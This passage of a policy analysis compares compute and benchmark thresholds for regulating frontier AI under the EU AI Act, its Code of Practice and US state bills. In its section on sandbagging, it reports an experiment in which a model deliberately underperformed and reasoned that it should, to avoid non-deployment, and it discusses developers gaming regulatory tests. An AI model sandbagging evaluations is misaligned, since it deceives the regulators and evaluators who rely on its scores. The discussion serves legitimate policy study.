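| Tracks the developer's resources | Directly | Indirectly |

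They base their case for outside checks on confidentiality. A cloud provider can confirm how many processors a customer used, and for how long, without seeing the customer's code or data. Capability results, however, may reveal how much a company has improved its methods, which it has commercial reasons to hide.

The last property is that a compute threshold places the cost of regulation mainly on developers with large budgets. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the processors for a final training run would cost about $7 million at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and $70 million at 10<sup>26</sup>. These estimates assume low rental prices and leave out staff and earlier experiments. A company that can spend that much on one run can probably also afford to evaluate the resulting model, while most university groups never come near the threshold.

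Compute is weakest as a measure of risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater capability, and greater capability tends to mean more risk, but each link is imperfect. If each had a correlation of 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A perfect capability test would have a correlation of 0.8 with risk, because only the last link would remain. A contaminated or saturated test would lose part of that advantage.

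Heim and Koessler therefore want capability evaluations to follow the compute filter, not replace it. But they warn that a set of capability tests can look more complete than it is, which can lead regulators to overlook other risks.

Heim and Koessler favor training compute mainly because it can be known early, is inexpensive to measure, can be verified by outsiders and is hard to game. The stated reasons for choosing compute only weakly support the common explanation that benchmarks leak and saturate. The closest is Heim and Koessler's brief remark that capability benchmarks may quickly become outdated. Their assessment of capability evaluations doesn't list leaked test questions as a problem. It does warn that a lack of common standards makes results easy to inflate, but the example is a company choosing which tests to run.

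The official EU texts also give practical reasons for using compute. Recital 111 asks the Commission to add benchmarks and does not criticize them. Recital 112 notes that providers plan their compute in advance and can therefore know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold. The Commission's guidelines also set a lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which helps to show whether a model is general-purpose. For that threshold, the Commission explains that compute combines model size and amount of data in a single number that is fairly easy to estimate. The Commission may later take benchmarks into account, and it is looking for other criteria that smaller companies could apply easily.

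The drafters may still have considered contamination and saturation, since negotiators don't record every reason for a compromise. But showing that these problems explain the EU's choice would require evidence from outside these texts.

### Better algorithms and the direction of updates

Critics of compute thresholds include Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, and people at the Canadian AI company Cohere. In 2024 Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere's research lab, questioned whether compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that the thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler defend them as a first filter, which can tolerate some errors and which regulators can update.

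The best-known objection to the compute threshold is that better training methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If that amount falls by a factor of three each year, an ability that took 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in August 2024, when the Act entered into force, would take about a ninth as much two years later, or 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A developer could then match the models that the threshold was meant to cover while staying below it.

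If the law is meant to cover a fixed dangerous ability, the threshold should therefore fall. But the EU's definition refers to the most advanced models of the day, and their compute has been growing. Heim and Koessler put the growth at about four times a year. On these assumptions, the two aims require very different thresholds:

| Date | To follow a fixed ability | To follow the most advanced models |
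|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| August 2025 | 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| August 2026 | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

By August 2026, an unchanged threshold would be nine times too high for the first aim and 16 times too low for the second. Regulators can update the threshold, but they first have to decide which aim it should serve. Heim and Koessler think the Act's wording favours the second, so the threshold should rise with the compute used to train the leading models.

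The number of covered models suggests the same. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of only one model available in the EU that had officially crossed the threshold, Inflection-2, and a few others that probably had. By April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross it in the coming months. That many models are unlikely to all be among the most advanced.

Cheaper hardware also brings more models up to the threshold. Heim and Koessler cite research in which the compute available for a given price doubled every 2.1 years. If that continued, the cost of processor time for a run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would have fallen from about $7 million in mid-2024 to $3.5 million by autumn 2026. More small companies could then afford to train a model at the threshold and would have to comply, though such models would be no more dangerous than before. Providers can use the rebuttal procedure to get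 weaker models exempted, but each case takes up the company's and the Commission's time.

### Reasoning training

A more serious objection is that some kinds of training add far more ability than others for the same compute. In an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a model that had extra training in step-by-step reasoning and spent longer on each answer. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and 50% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, while o1-high scored 77% and 95%. The extra training probably took less than 10% of the compute used for GPT-4o's pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

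These figures are partly guesses, because OpenAI hasn't published the compute and Epoch AI is not certain that o1 was built on GPT-4o. Some of the gain also comes from spending longer on answers. Still, a rise of 29 points on GPQA Diamond is well outside the test's margin of error. Similarly, R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, improved from 10% to 71% on a mathematics competition during reasoning training that used a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training.

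Suppose a provider uses 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for pre-training and another 10% for reasoning training. The total is 5.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, well below the EU threshold, but the model may outperform models trained with three times as much compute and no reasoning training.

The AI Act partly answers this objection because it already counts compute from later training. As companies use more compute to train models to reason, more of their models will cross the threshold. Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training had grown about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. That pace can't last once reasoning training accounts for most of the compute, but the growth weakens Heim and Koessler's advice to count pre-training alone. When they gave that advice, later training usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about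 14% for the language models they knew of.

Heim and Koessler expected later training to improve models by as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute would, and suggested that regulators could allow for this with a roughly tenfold safety margin. They also expected the largest models to stay ahead, because developers can apply the same improvements to them. Companies normally will, so compute remains a good way to identify the leading models. It works less well for a law about a fixed danger, because a smaller model may reach that level of danger while staying below the compute threshold.

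Epoch AI doubts that revising the threshold alone can solve the problem. Regulators could account for steady progress in pre-training by updating the threshold periodically. But nobody yet has a reliable way to convert reasoning-training compute into an equivalent amount of pre-training compute, and the effect of one may depend on the quality of the other.

### Distillation, tools and narrow models

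In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". An early example was DistilBERT, a language model from 2019. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% as much training compute. More recently, Meta used distillation from a much larger model, Behemoth, to train the small and medium-sized versions of Llama 4.

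When a student model is distilled from a teacher model, the Commission's guidelines don't count the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. If training the teacher took 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and training the student took 6 × 10<sup>24</sup>, the student is below the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold, although much of its ability comes from the teacher's training. If the company never puts the teacher on the market, the presumption may cover neither model.

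The guidelines may still cover some student models. The Commission treats everything that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, and it mentions distillation as a technique that blurs a model's boundaries. If a company distils its own covered model, the student might therefore count as part of that model. This argument is much weaker if the student had its own pre-training run or if a different company trained it. In either case, the Commission would have to rely on designation.

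The compute used to generate synthetic data is easier to count, but only in some cases. When one model generates private training data for another, the provider must include that compute, even for examples it discards. The compute behind publicly available synthetic data is excluded, because a provider may be unable to tell that data apart from other public text. A company could in theory lower its total by publishing the data it generated, but its competitors could then use it too.

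The guidelines also exclude the compute used to train reward models, which score another model's answers during training. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI researchers partly credited such models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Counting this compute would make the total more complete, but providers would have to trace the contributions of many separate models, and one of the main arguments for using compute is that it is simple to estimate.

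Training compute does not include the tools a model receives after training. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, lets a model work with files and run programs, which makes it much better at programming without further training. A benchmark can measure this improvement only if its harness includes the same tools. The Act deals with the improvement through designation, since recital 111 mentions the tools a model can use among the criteria.

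The Act's systemic-risk rules apply only to general-purpose models, so they also exclude narrow systems, such as those that only play chess or predict the weather, however much compute went into training them. A specialised biology model would not be covered even if it posed a serious danger. Heim and Koessler note that biological design tools generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to catch them would cover a very large number of developers. They are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for such tools at all. A direct test of the dangerous ability would suit this problem better than a lower compute threshold or a high score on a general benchmark.

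### How each kind of threshold goes out of date

FrontierMath Tier 4 lasted 14 months before the best model came close to the maximum score. Over the same period, at the rates assumed above, a compute threshold would become 3.6 times too high to capture a fixed ability, or 5 times too low to capture only the most advanced models. The Commission could correct this large error by setting a new number on the same scale, because compute has no maximum. A threshold on FrontierMath Tier 4 has almost no room left to rise, so correcting it would require a different test, a new harness and a new argument for where to put the line.

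An outdated benchmark threshold is easier to notice than an outdated compute threshold, because the leading models' scores visibly cluster near 100%, while training compute offers no comparable sign. No numerical threshold requires the provider of a distilled model below the compute limit to notify anyone, and the Commission may learn how capable the model is only after somebody tests it.

Benchmarks could help with this without becoming the legal threshold. The Commission could run several current tests on new models and investigate any model that was trained with less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP but scored close to the leading models. Leaked answers would cause some unnecessary investigations, but a score alone would not impose new duties on any provider. The Commission would need to replace the tests often, which is easier when they are part of an internal procedure than when they are written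 into law.

The Commission can update the compute threshold, but more than two years after the Act entered into force, it appears to have left the number unchanged despite requests from experts and governments. Heim and Koessler mention that the threshold could instead be tied to the model with the highest training compute, for example at one-tenth of its total, so that it would adjust without regular decisions. This would suit the Act's relative definition. But companies often keep their compute secret, so a provider might not know where the threshold was, and one company's very large training run could suddenly release its competitors' models from their duties.

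## A weighted benchmark score proposed for the EU AI Act

The Commission has not yet added benchmarks to Article 51, but it has received a detailed proposal for doing so. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) combines a model's scores on several tests into one number and sets a threshold for that number. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, released the study in October 2025 with five others by outside experts, to inform how the Act is applied. The study has no legal force and, according to a notice at the front, doesn't necessarily reflect the Commission's position. It also leaves open whether its method is suitable for classifying models under the Act.

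### How four test scores become one number

Hobbhahn and colleagues start with a set of public tests that cover different skills. Their worked example uses four. MMLU-Pro asks ten-option multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, GPQA Diamond covers graduate-level science, MATH level 5 contains the hardest problems of a mathematics benchmark, and HumanEval consists of short programming tasks. For a real threshold, they would add parts of SWE-bench Verified and of MLE-Bench, which tests machine-learning engineering. As a rough guide, a test should cost no more than $1,000 to run and require no more than three days of work from one skilled person.

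Models that do well on one of these tests usually do well on the others. Principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method, uses such correlations to summarise many measurements in a few numbers. On a graph with one dot per model, placed by its scores on a science test and a coding test, the dots would form a long, narrow cloud that slopes upwards. PCA finds the line through the cloud along which the dots are most spread out. This line is called the first principal component, and a model's position along it summarises both scores. With four tests the cloud has four dimensions, but the calculation is the same.

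Before looking for the line, the researchers put the tests on a common scale. From each score, x, they subtract the average of all models on that test, m, and divide by the standard deviation, s, which measures how widely the scores vary. PCA then supplies a number, c, for each test, which reflects how strongly that test lines up with the common direction. The model's overall score is the sum over all tests:

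score = Σ c × (x − m)/s

For the 33 models that Hobbhahn and colleagues tested, the overall score simplifies to a weighted sum of four test scores, minus 5.25. The weights are 3.27 for GPQA Diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro, 2.30 for MATH level 5 and 1.98 for HumanEval.

The test scores enter as fractions, so 70% is 0.70, and a model with average results on all four tests scores 0. GPQA Diamond has the largest weight because the models' scores on it varied least, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points compared with 20 to 24 on the other tests. A one-point gain on GPQA Diamond is therefore larger relative to the spread of scores and adds more to the total. When results are measured in standard deviations, the four tests have almost equal weight.

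Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret the first component as general capability, though they concede that more analysis is needed to show what it means. The component accounts for 69% of the variation in the scores, so it leaves out almost a third of the differences between models, such as particular strength in mathematics. They expect a plain average of the four scores to give nearly the same result, and recommend a simplified version like this if the regulator wants something easy to explain. The choice of weights is therefore a minor issue, and most of the difficulty lies in deciding where to set the threshold.

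### Drawing the line at GPT-4o

To set the threshold, the regulator picks a model that it considers borderline and uses that model's score. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose OpenAI's GPT-4o for illustration, which put the line at 0.99. Nine of the 33 models reached it, including GPT-4o itself. Here are three of the models, with the scores from the study:

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Weighted score |
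|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.4% | 44.9% | 60.3% | 82.3% | 1.11 |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 |

For GPT-4o the calculation is 2.60 × 0.735 + 3.27 × 0.439 + 2.30 × 0.476 + 1.98 × 0.902 − 5.25, or about 0.98. This differs from 0.99 because the weights are rounded.

Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, passes the threshold because it scores 13 points higher than GPT-4o in mathematics, which makes up for scoring 8 points lower in coding. Any weighted sum lets strong results offset weak ones. That makes sense for a measure of general capability, but it would also let a model with one dangerous skill stay below the threshold because of weak results elsewhere.

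Llama 3.1 405B falls well below the benchmark line at GPT-4o's level, mostly because of its GPQA Diamond score, but its training used nearly four times the compute at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities. Qwen2.5-72B could be the opposite case. If Alibaba trained this 72-billion-parameter model on as many tokens as Meta used for Llama, the training compute would be about 6.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, below the Act's threshold. The benchmark line would then cover the smaller model and exclude the larger one, which is the kind of correction supporters of capability thresholds hope for.

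But the result for Qwen2.5-72B depends on who tested GPT-4o. Epoch AI lists a GPQA Diamond score of 49% for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. With that figure in place of 43.9%, the line would rise to 1.16 and Qwen2.5-72B would no longer reach it. Neither result is necessarily wrong, since Epoch AI's conditions might have raised Qwen's score too, but the reference model and the models compared with it must be tested under identical conditions. Epoch AI also measured 55% on GPQA Diamond for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet whose developer had announced 65%, and attributed the gap to test settings. A ten-point difference on that test changes the weighted score by 0.33, and three of the 33 models were less than 0.33 below the line.

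Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore want the regulator to prescribe the procedure, including the number of runs and the tools for agent tests. Problems in their own data illustrate why. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored −2.66, near the bottom of the list, because it kept reaching its token limit before giving an answer. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, has a MATH score of 73%, higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, which is almost certainly wrong. The researchers describe the exercise as a proof of concept with known failures and say a real one would have to be far more rigorous.

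They also checked how much the ranking changes when the data change. Removing any one test left a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of at least 0.91 with the original order, which means that fewer than 5% of all pairs of models swapped places. That is a good result for a ranking, but a legal threshold depends on the few models close to it. Mistral Large fell 0.05 short of the threshold, and three or four more correct answers on GPQA Diamond would have closed the gap.

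### The same formula a year later

A perfect model would score 4.90. The best of the 33 models, OpenAI's o3-mini, already scored 3.11 in early 2025, and leading models soon did much better on the tests. Grok 4, released in July 2025, scored 87% on GPQA Diamond, according to Epoch AI. By spring 2026, the three best scores on that test were about 92%, 91% and 90%, and GPT-5 had reached 98% on MATH level 5.

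Suppose a leading model of 2026 scored 92% on GPQA Diamond, 98% on MATH level 5 and 97% on HumanEval, which o3-mini had already achieved, and assume it scored 90% on MMLU-Pro.

| Model | Weighted score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.99 |
| o3-mini | 3.11 |
| Imagined leading model of 2026 | 4.27 |
| Perfect score on all four tests | 4.90 |

The hypothetical model scores only 0.63 below the maximum, less than a third of the gap between GPT-4o and o3-mini. A later model could be far more capable but could not gain more than that. Errors in the benchmarks' answer keys probably reduce the possible gain further. If the regulator raised the threshold to 4.27, a two-point difference on GPQA Diamond, which changes the weighted score by 0.07, could decide which companies had extra duties.

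The proposal has a rule for retiring saturated tests, but it takes effect late. A test counts as saturated when the three most capable models all score within 1 percentage point of its ceiling, which the regulator may lower to allow for faulty questions. In spring 2026, GPQA Diamond would not have counted as saturated whatever the ceiling, because its three best scores were 2 points apart. Nor would MATH level 5 unless the regulator had lowered its ceiling, because even the best score was nearly 2 points short of 100%. The saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues, which compares the gap between leading models with its statistical uncertainty, would give an earlier warning.

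Recalculating the weights could make matters worse, because the formula divides by the standard deviation and so gives a very large weight to a test on which all models score about the same. If the regulator filled its table with only recent models and their HumanEval scores had a standard deviation of 1 point instead of about 24, each point would count more than 20 times as much, although much of the remaining difference between models would be noise. Hobbhahn and colleagues avoid this by asking for a table that spans a large range of performance. The regulator would therefore have to keep weak old models in the table and run them on every new test. It would also need continued access to the reference model, which its developer may have withdrawn.

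The recommended basket of tests includes 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that OpenAI abandoned about four months after the proposal came out. Replacing it would have been easy in a research project, but in a legal instrument the new test would have changed the weights, the threshold and possibly the list of covered models.

Leaks are harder to deal with, because under this design companies can assess themselves only if the tests are public. The researchers suggest that the regulator could run its own hidden tests, or offer them through an interface that doesn't reveal the questions. That would protect the answers but reduce the transparency and convenience that made benchmarks attractive for self-assessment.

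### Sandbagging when a low score pays

Models can lower their scores on purpose when they have a reason to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and warned it that it would not be deployed if more than 50% of its answers were correct. The model scored lower than it did without the warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. Because the researchers supplied both the goal and the threat, the experiment doesn't show how often a model would deliberately underperform unprompted.

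A legal threshold gives the developer a similar incentive to sandbag, though under the weighted formula alone the sandbagging would have to be drastic. OpenAI would have had to lower o3-mini's results by about 21 points on every test to bring its score below GPT-4o's, and scoring zero only on MMLU-Pro would not have been enough.

However, the proposal includes a shortcut that makes this much easier. To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues would test models in stages. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would be presumed not to have high-impact capabilities and would take no further tests. OpenAI could therefore have ended the process by lowering o3-mini's score on that one test from 79% to 64%. The percentages are only illustrative, but any version in which a single low score ends the testing has this weakness. Random checks on exempted models would reduce it.

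Hobbhahn and colleagues propose banning companies from training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score. Statistical analysis or whistleblowers could reveal violations. Under the proposal, if the regulator gets a substantially better result with the method a company claims to have used, the regulator's result would count. Hobbhahn and colleagues also expect companies to avoid low scores because customers would take them as a sign of a poor product.

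That last safeguard weakens as tests age. Developers have already stopped publishing scores on some saturated benchmarks, and a poor result does a company little harm if no customer looks at the test. A company could also advertise its results on newer tests and submit low ones on the official basket. The regulator's right to retest is a stronger deterrent, if the regulator has the staff to use it.

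### Updating the line every six months

Hobbhahn and colleagues want the regulator to review the tests, thresholds and instructions every six months, possibly with an expert group. Their own example shows the need for regular reviews, because they used GPT-4o as the reference for February 2025 but wrote that OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic by July.

EU procedure is poorly suited to that pace. The Commission can supplement the Act's benchmarks through delegated acts, but Article 97 requires it to consult experts from every member state first. The European Parliament or the Council can revoke this power at any time. They have three months to object to each act, and either can extend this by another three. Drafting and consultation take additional time, so one update could still be under scrutiny when the next was due.

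The Commission could instead adopt the method once, by delegated act, and leave the list of tests to guidelines. That would be faster, but a company could argue in court that changing the tests changes the threshold and so requires the full procedure. The formula would be easiest to update if the Commission used it only as evidence, for example when deciding whether to designate a model or accept a rebuttal. An outdated number would then not automatically determine any company's duties.

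### Adding safety benchmarks

A model's general capability differs from how dangerous it is. Vanschoren (2025), one of the three researchers, examines this gap in a companion study, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, and proposes considering harmful tendencies as well as capabilities. Safety benchmarks measure, for example, how often a model answers dangerous requests or how well it can carry out a cyberattack.

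Testing would have two tiers. All general-purpose models would undergo a cheap capability screen and short tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models that exceed the capability threshold, or are meant for high-risk fields such as medical diagnosis, would then undergo more expensive tests for particular dangers.

This saves effort, but it is hard to reconcile with Vanschoren's own argument that a model can be dangerous without being among the most capable. A model with modest general scores and unusual knowledge of pathogens could score too low to be flagged by the capability screen and show no sign of manipulation. It would then never be given the biological tests unless its developer intended it for a high-risk field.

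The tests also differ in maturity. Vanschoren considers cybersecurity testing quite mature, but says the evaluation of manipulation and loss of control is in its early stages. For loss of control, the study points to METR's time horizon, which has since reached the limit of what it can measure. Vanschoren suggests extending the six-month updates to safety benchmarks.

Leaked questions have the opposite effect on tests that reward refusal. They can make a model look safer than it is, because the developer can train it to refuse exactly those dangerous prompts. AI Luminate, a safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, mixes public and private prompts to make this harder.

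### The Code of Practice and its reference models

European practice already includes one comparison of benchmark scores, in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission describes the Code as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Code lets companies do less for a model covered by the systemic-risk rules if it is no riskier than one already assessed, but it doesn't determine which models those rules cover.

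The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) calls the older model a "safe reference model". It must have been on the market before the Code appeared, or have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The company must also know enough about how it works, and have no other reason to consider its risks unacceptable. A new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

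- the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause serious harm
- its scores on relevant, up-to-date and light-weight benchmarks are all equal to or lower than those of the reference model, within a negligible margin
- no known difference between the models would materially increase the risk

Such a model doesn't need an independent external evaluation, and the company doesn't have to publish a summary of its risk report. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the steps it skipped.

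Every score must be equal to or lower than the reference model's, so a lower score on one test can't offset a higher score on another. On the four tests in the table above, Llama 3.1 405B would meet the benchmark condition with GPT-4o as its reference. Qwen2.5-72B would not, because it scores higher than GPT-4o in mathematics and slightly higher in science. Meta could hardly use GPT-4o as a reference, though, since it lacks inside knowledge of OpenAI's model. Companies will mostly compare new models with their own earlier ones.

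Saturation is more dangerous here than in a rule that triggers duties. If the reference model and a much stronger successor both score 97% on an easy test, the successor meets the benchmark condition. The Code reduces this risk by requiring up-to-date tests, a safety margin for measurement error, and the check for other known differences. It also tells companies to guard against sandbagging in their full evaluations. But a company whose model underperforms on the light tests may avoid the outside evaluators most likely to notice.

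### Relative and fixed lines

A threshold defined by comparison with a reference model can be updated as the technology advances or stay fixed. Hobbhahn and colleagues would update it so that it continues to separate the most advanced models from the rest. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers that are behind the leaders, gives the general capabilities of the leading models of early 2024 as an example of a threshold, which would stay fixed at that level.

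A moving threshold fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities and keeps the number of regulated companies manageable. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety rules assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement published with the *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the compute threshold within a few years, and asked the Commission to explore capability-related thresholds, among other remedies.

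Raising the threshold removes models from the category without changing their abilities or making them safer. In the study's data, moving it from GPT-4o's score to o1-preview's would cut the number of covered models from nine to two. Excluding the other seven would be a mistake if any of them could help someone make a weapon.

A company's duties would also depend on its competitors, as they would under a compute threshold tied to the largest training run. A fixed threshold is easier to plan for and keeps covering a dangerous ability however common it becomes. But to set one, the regulator must identify which level of ability is dangerous, and choosing GPT-4o or any other reference model does not establish that.

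## American states: from a benchmark clause to compute and revenue

Hobbhahn and colleagues set their illustrative threshold at the score of an existing model, GPT-4o. In 2024, California's legislature considered a bill that used benchmarks to compare models with one that nobody had yet trained. The benchmark clause stayed in the bill for four months, and the governor vetoed the rest of the bill that September. California's current law, which New York has since followed closely, uses training compute and company revenue instead.

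### The benchmark clause in SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. The bill would have required developers of "covered models" to protect them from theft, be able to shut them down, and keep them off the market if they posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The first version, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024), covered models whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2024. It also covered any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on the benchmarks commonly used for leading models.

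The bill named neither a benchmark nor a score, and left the comparison to industry practice and standards organisations. The industry could therefore replace a saturated test without waiting for an amendment, which a fixed percentage would not have allowed. But developers had little idea whether the bill covered them. In June 2024, *SB 1047* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2024), an analysis for state legislators, put the training compute of the most advanced models at roughly a tenth of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Before training, when the first duties applied, a developer therefore had to estimate the scores of a model trained with about ten times as much compute as any in existence, and then predict whether its own model would match them.

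The estimate also depended on how the hypothetical model was trained. A model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have set a much higher standard with reasoning training than without it.

The definition also covered a model that fell below the threshold on a specific benchmark but had similar general capability. This would have made sandbagging on a single test less useful, but it would also have replaced a measurable threshold with a judgement of general capability.

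A developer could also use benchmarks to avoid most of the precautions, if it expected its model to score lower, on all the relevant benchmarks, than a model that clearly lacked dangerous abilities or one that was already exempt. It had to certify this under penalty of perjury. Saturation would have made this exemption harder to use. If the new model and the older one both scored 97% on an easy test, the new model would not qualify, even if it did much worse on every harder test. The EU's Code of Practice accepts equal scores, so a saturated test can help a stronger model qualify there.

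The legislature amended the clause on 16 April. The amended *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) covered a model if its training compute was large enough for developers to expect it to perform at least as well as a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2024. Benchmarks now served mainly to convert the compute of later years into its 2024 equivalent.

The new wording fixed the standard at the 2024 level. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, a model could reach that level with about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by autumn 2026 and 10<sup>24</sup> by the end of 2028. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* describes how fixed definitions of "frontier" AI in general eventually include models far behind the best.

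### Why Wiener removed the clause

Wiener deleted the clause in the amendments of 5 June 2024. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, critics feared that the bill would gradually cover smaller models and their developers. He kept the 10<sup>26</sup> figure but added a condition that the compute must cost more than $100 million at market prices. He said the change would focus the bill on well-resourced developers and leave start-ups free to innovate.

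The AI Alliance, an industry group that supports open-source AI, also objected to the bill's "undefined benchmarks" and said the bill seemed intended to hold open-source AI at its 2024 level. THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) still quoted this criticism in August, two months after the benchmark clause was removed.

Neither objection was about leaked questions or tests near their ceiling. The fear that small models would reach the 2024 standard is related to saturation, since the same progress causes both, but the critics were concerned about the cost of the duties for small developers rather than the accuracy of the tests. SB 1047 therefore gives little support to the claim that legislators choose compute because benchmarks leak and saturate.

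Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the original definition would have become stricter as training methods improved, while the amended one would become weaker as computing got cheaper. By Heim and Koessler's figures, a 10<sup>26</sup> run cost about $70 million in 2024, and that cost halves every 2.1 years.

| Rule | Lowest compute covered, mid-2024 | Lowest compute covered, autumn 2026 |
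|---|---|---|
| Benchmark clause | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and $100 million | 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 2.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |

On these assumptions, which ignore inflation, the two thresholds would have differed by a factor of 29 after just over two years. With better training methods as well, a model just below the cost threshold in autumn 2026 could have had abilities that would have required nearly 3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in 2024.

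Mowshowitz nevertheless hoped the practical effect would be small, because the leading developers would soon spend far more than $100 million on a model and weaker models could have used the exemption anyway.

Later that month, the Assembly committee proposed removing the exemption as well. It also wanted a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, to update the compute figure every year from 2027. The committee recognised that 10<sup>26</sup> could prove too high, if better data and designs one day made a 10<sup>25</sup> model dangerous, or too low, if 10<sup>26</sup> models turned out to be harmless and the paperwork for them overwhelmed the regulator. The Division could correct the compute figure by regulation, but only the legislature could change the $100 million figure.

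### The governor's veto

California's governor vetoed the bill on 29 September (Newsom, 2024). In his veto message, he asked whether a threshold should depend on the cost and amount of computation or on a system's actual risks. He warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored where people would use a model and would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

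Newsom's message objects to compute and cost as measures of danger. It does not criticize benchmarks, which no longer determined the bill's scope. He called for rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do, which is closer to an argument for testing capabilities than against it. But a year later he signed a law with the same 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, though with much lighter duties.

### An 80% line in a draft for Congress

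A more explicit benchmark threshold appeared in April 2024, in the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (Center for AI Policy, 2024). The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, wrote this model law for Congress, which did not enact it. *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, a clause-by-clause commentary on the draft, describes a combination of compute and test scores. Systems trained with less than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would initially count as "low-concern". Above that, a developer would have to register its training plan and test the system every month. If the system scored 80% on any listed benchmark, it would count as "high-concern" and need a permit, so the developer would have to stop training.

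This rule is clearer than the one in SB 1047, but the word "any" means that a model has to reach the threshold on only one listed test. Once the easiest test was saturated, every reasonably capable model above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would meet the threshold, whatever its results on the others.

The risk of a false alarm from chance errors also grows with the number of tests. Suppose the list contained five tests of 198 questions each, and a system had a true ability of 75% on all of them. Its chance of reaching 80% by luck would be about 5% on each test but about 23% on at least one of the five, if the errors were independent. That might be acceptable for a screening trigger, but a rule that interrupts an expensive training run needs a lower rate of false alarms.

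The draft required a yearly review of whether the thresholds for high-concern systems were still adequate. As the commentary points out, the review should also have covered whether they were still necessary. A saturated test could be judged adequate because it would catch every dangerous system, even though it would also catch most of the harmless ones.

### The laws in force

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, put the report's recommendations into law. *SB 53* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025) calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

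SB 53 has two tiers. The definitions and duties below follow the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Publish transparency reports, report critical safety incidents, set up internal channels for whistleblowers |
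| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had over $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year | Also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, review it yearly, and send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |

The compute threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times the EU's, so Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU threshold but well below California's. The European Commission can also bring a smaller model under the EU's rules because of its capabilities, and SB 53 has no equivalent power.

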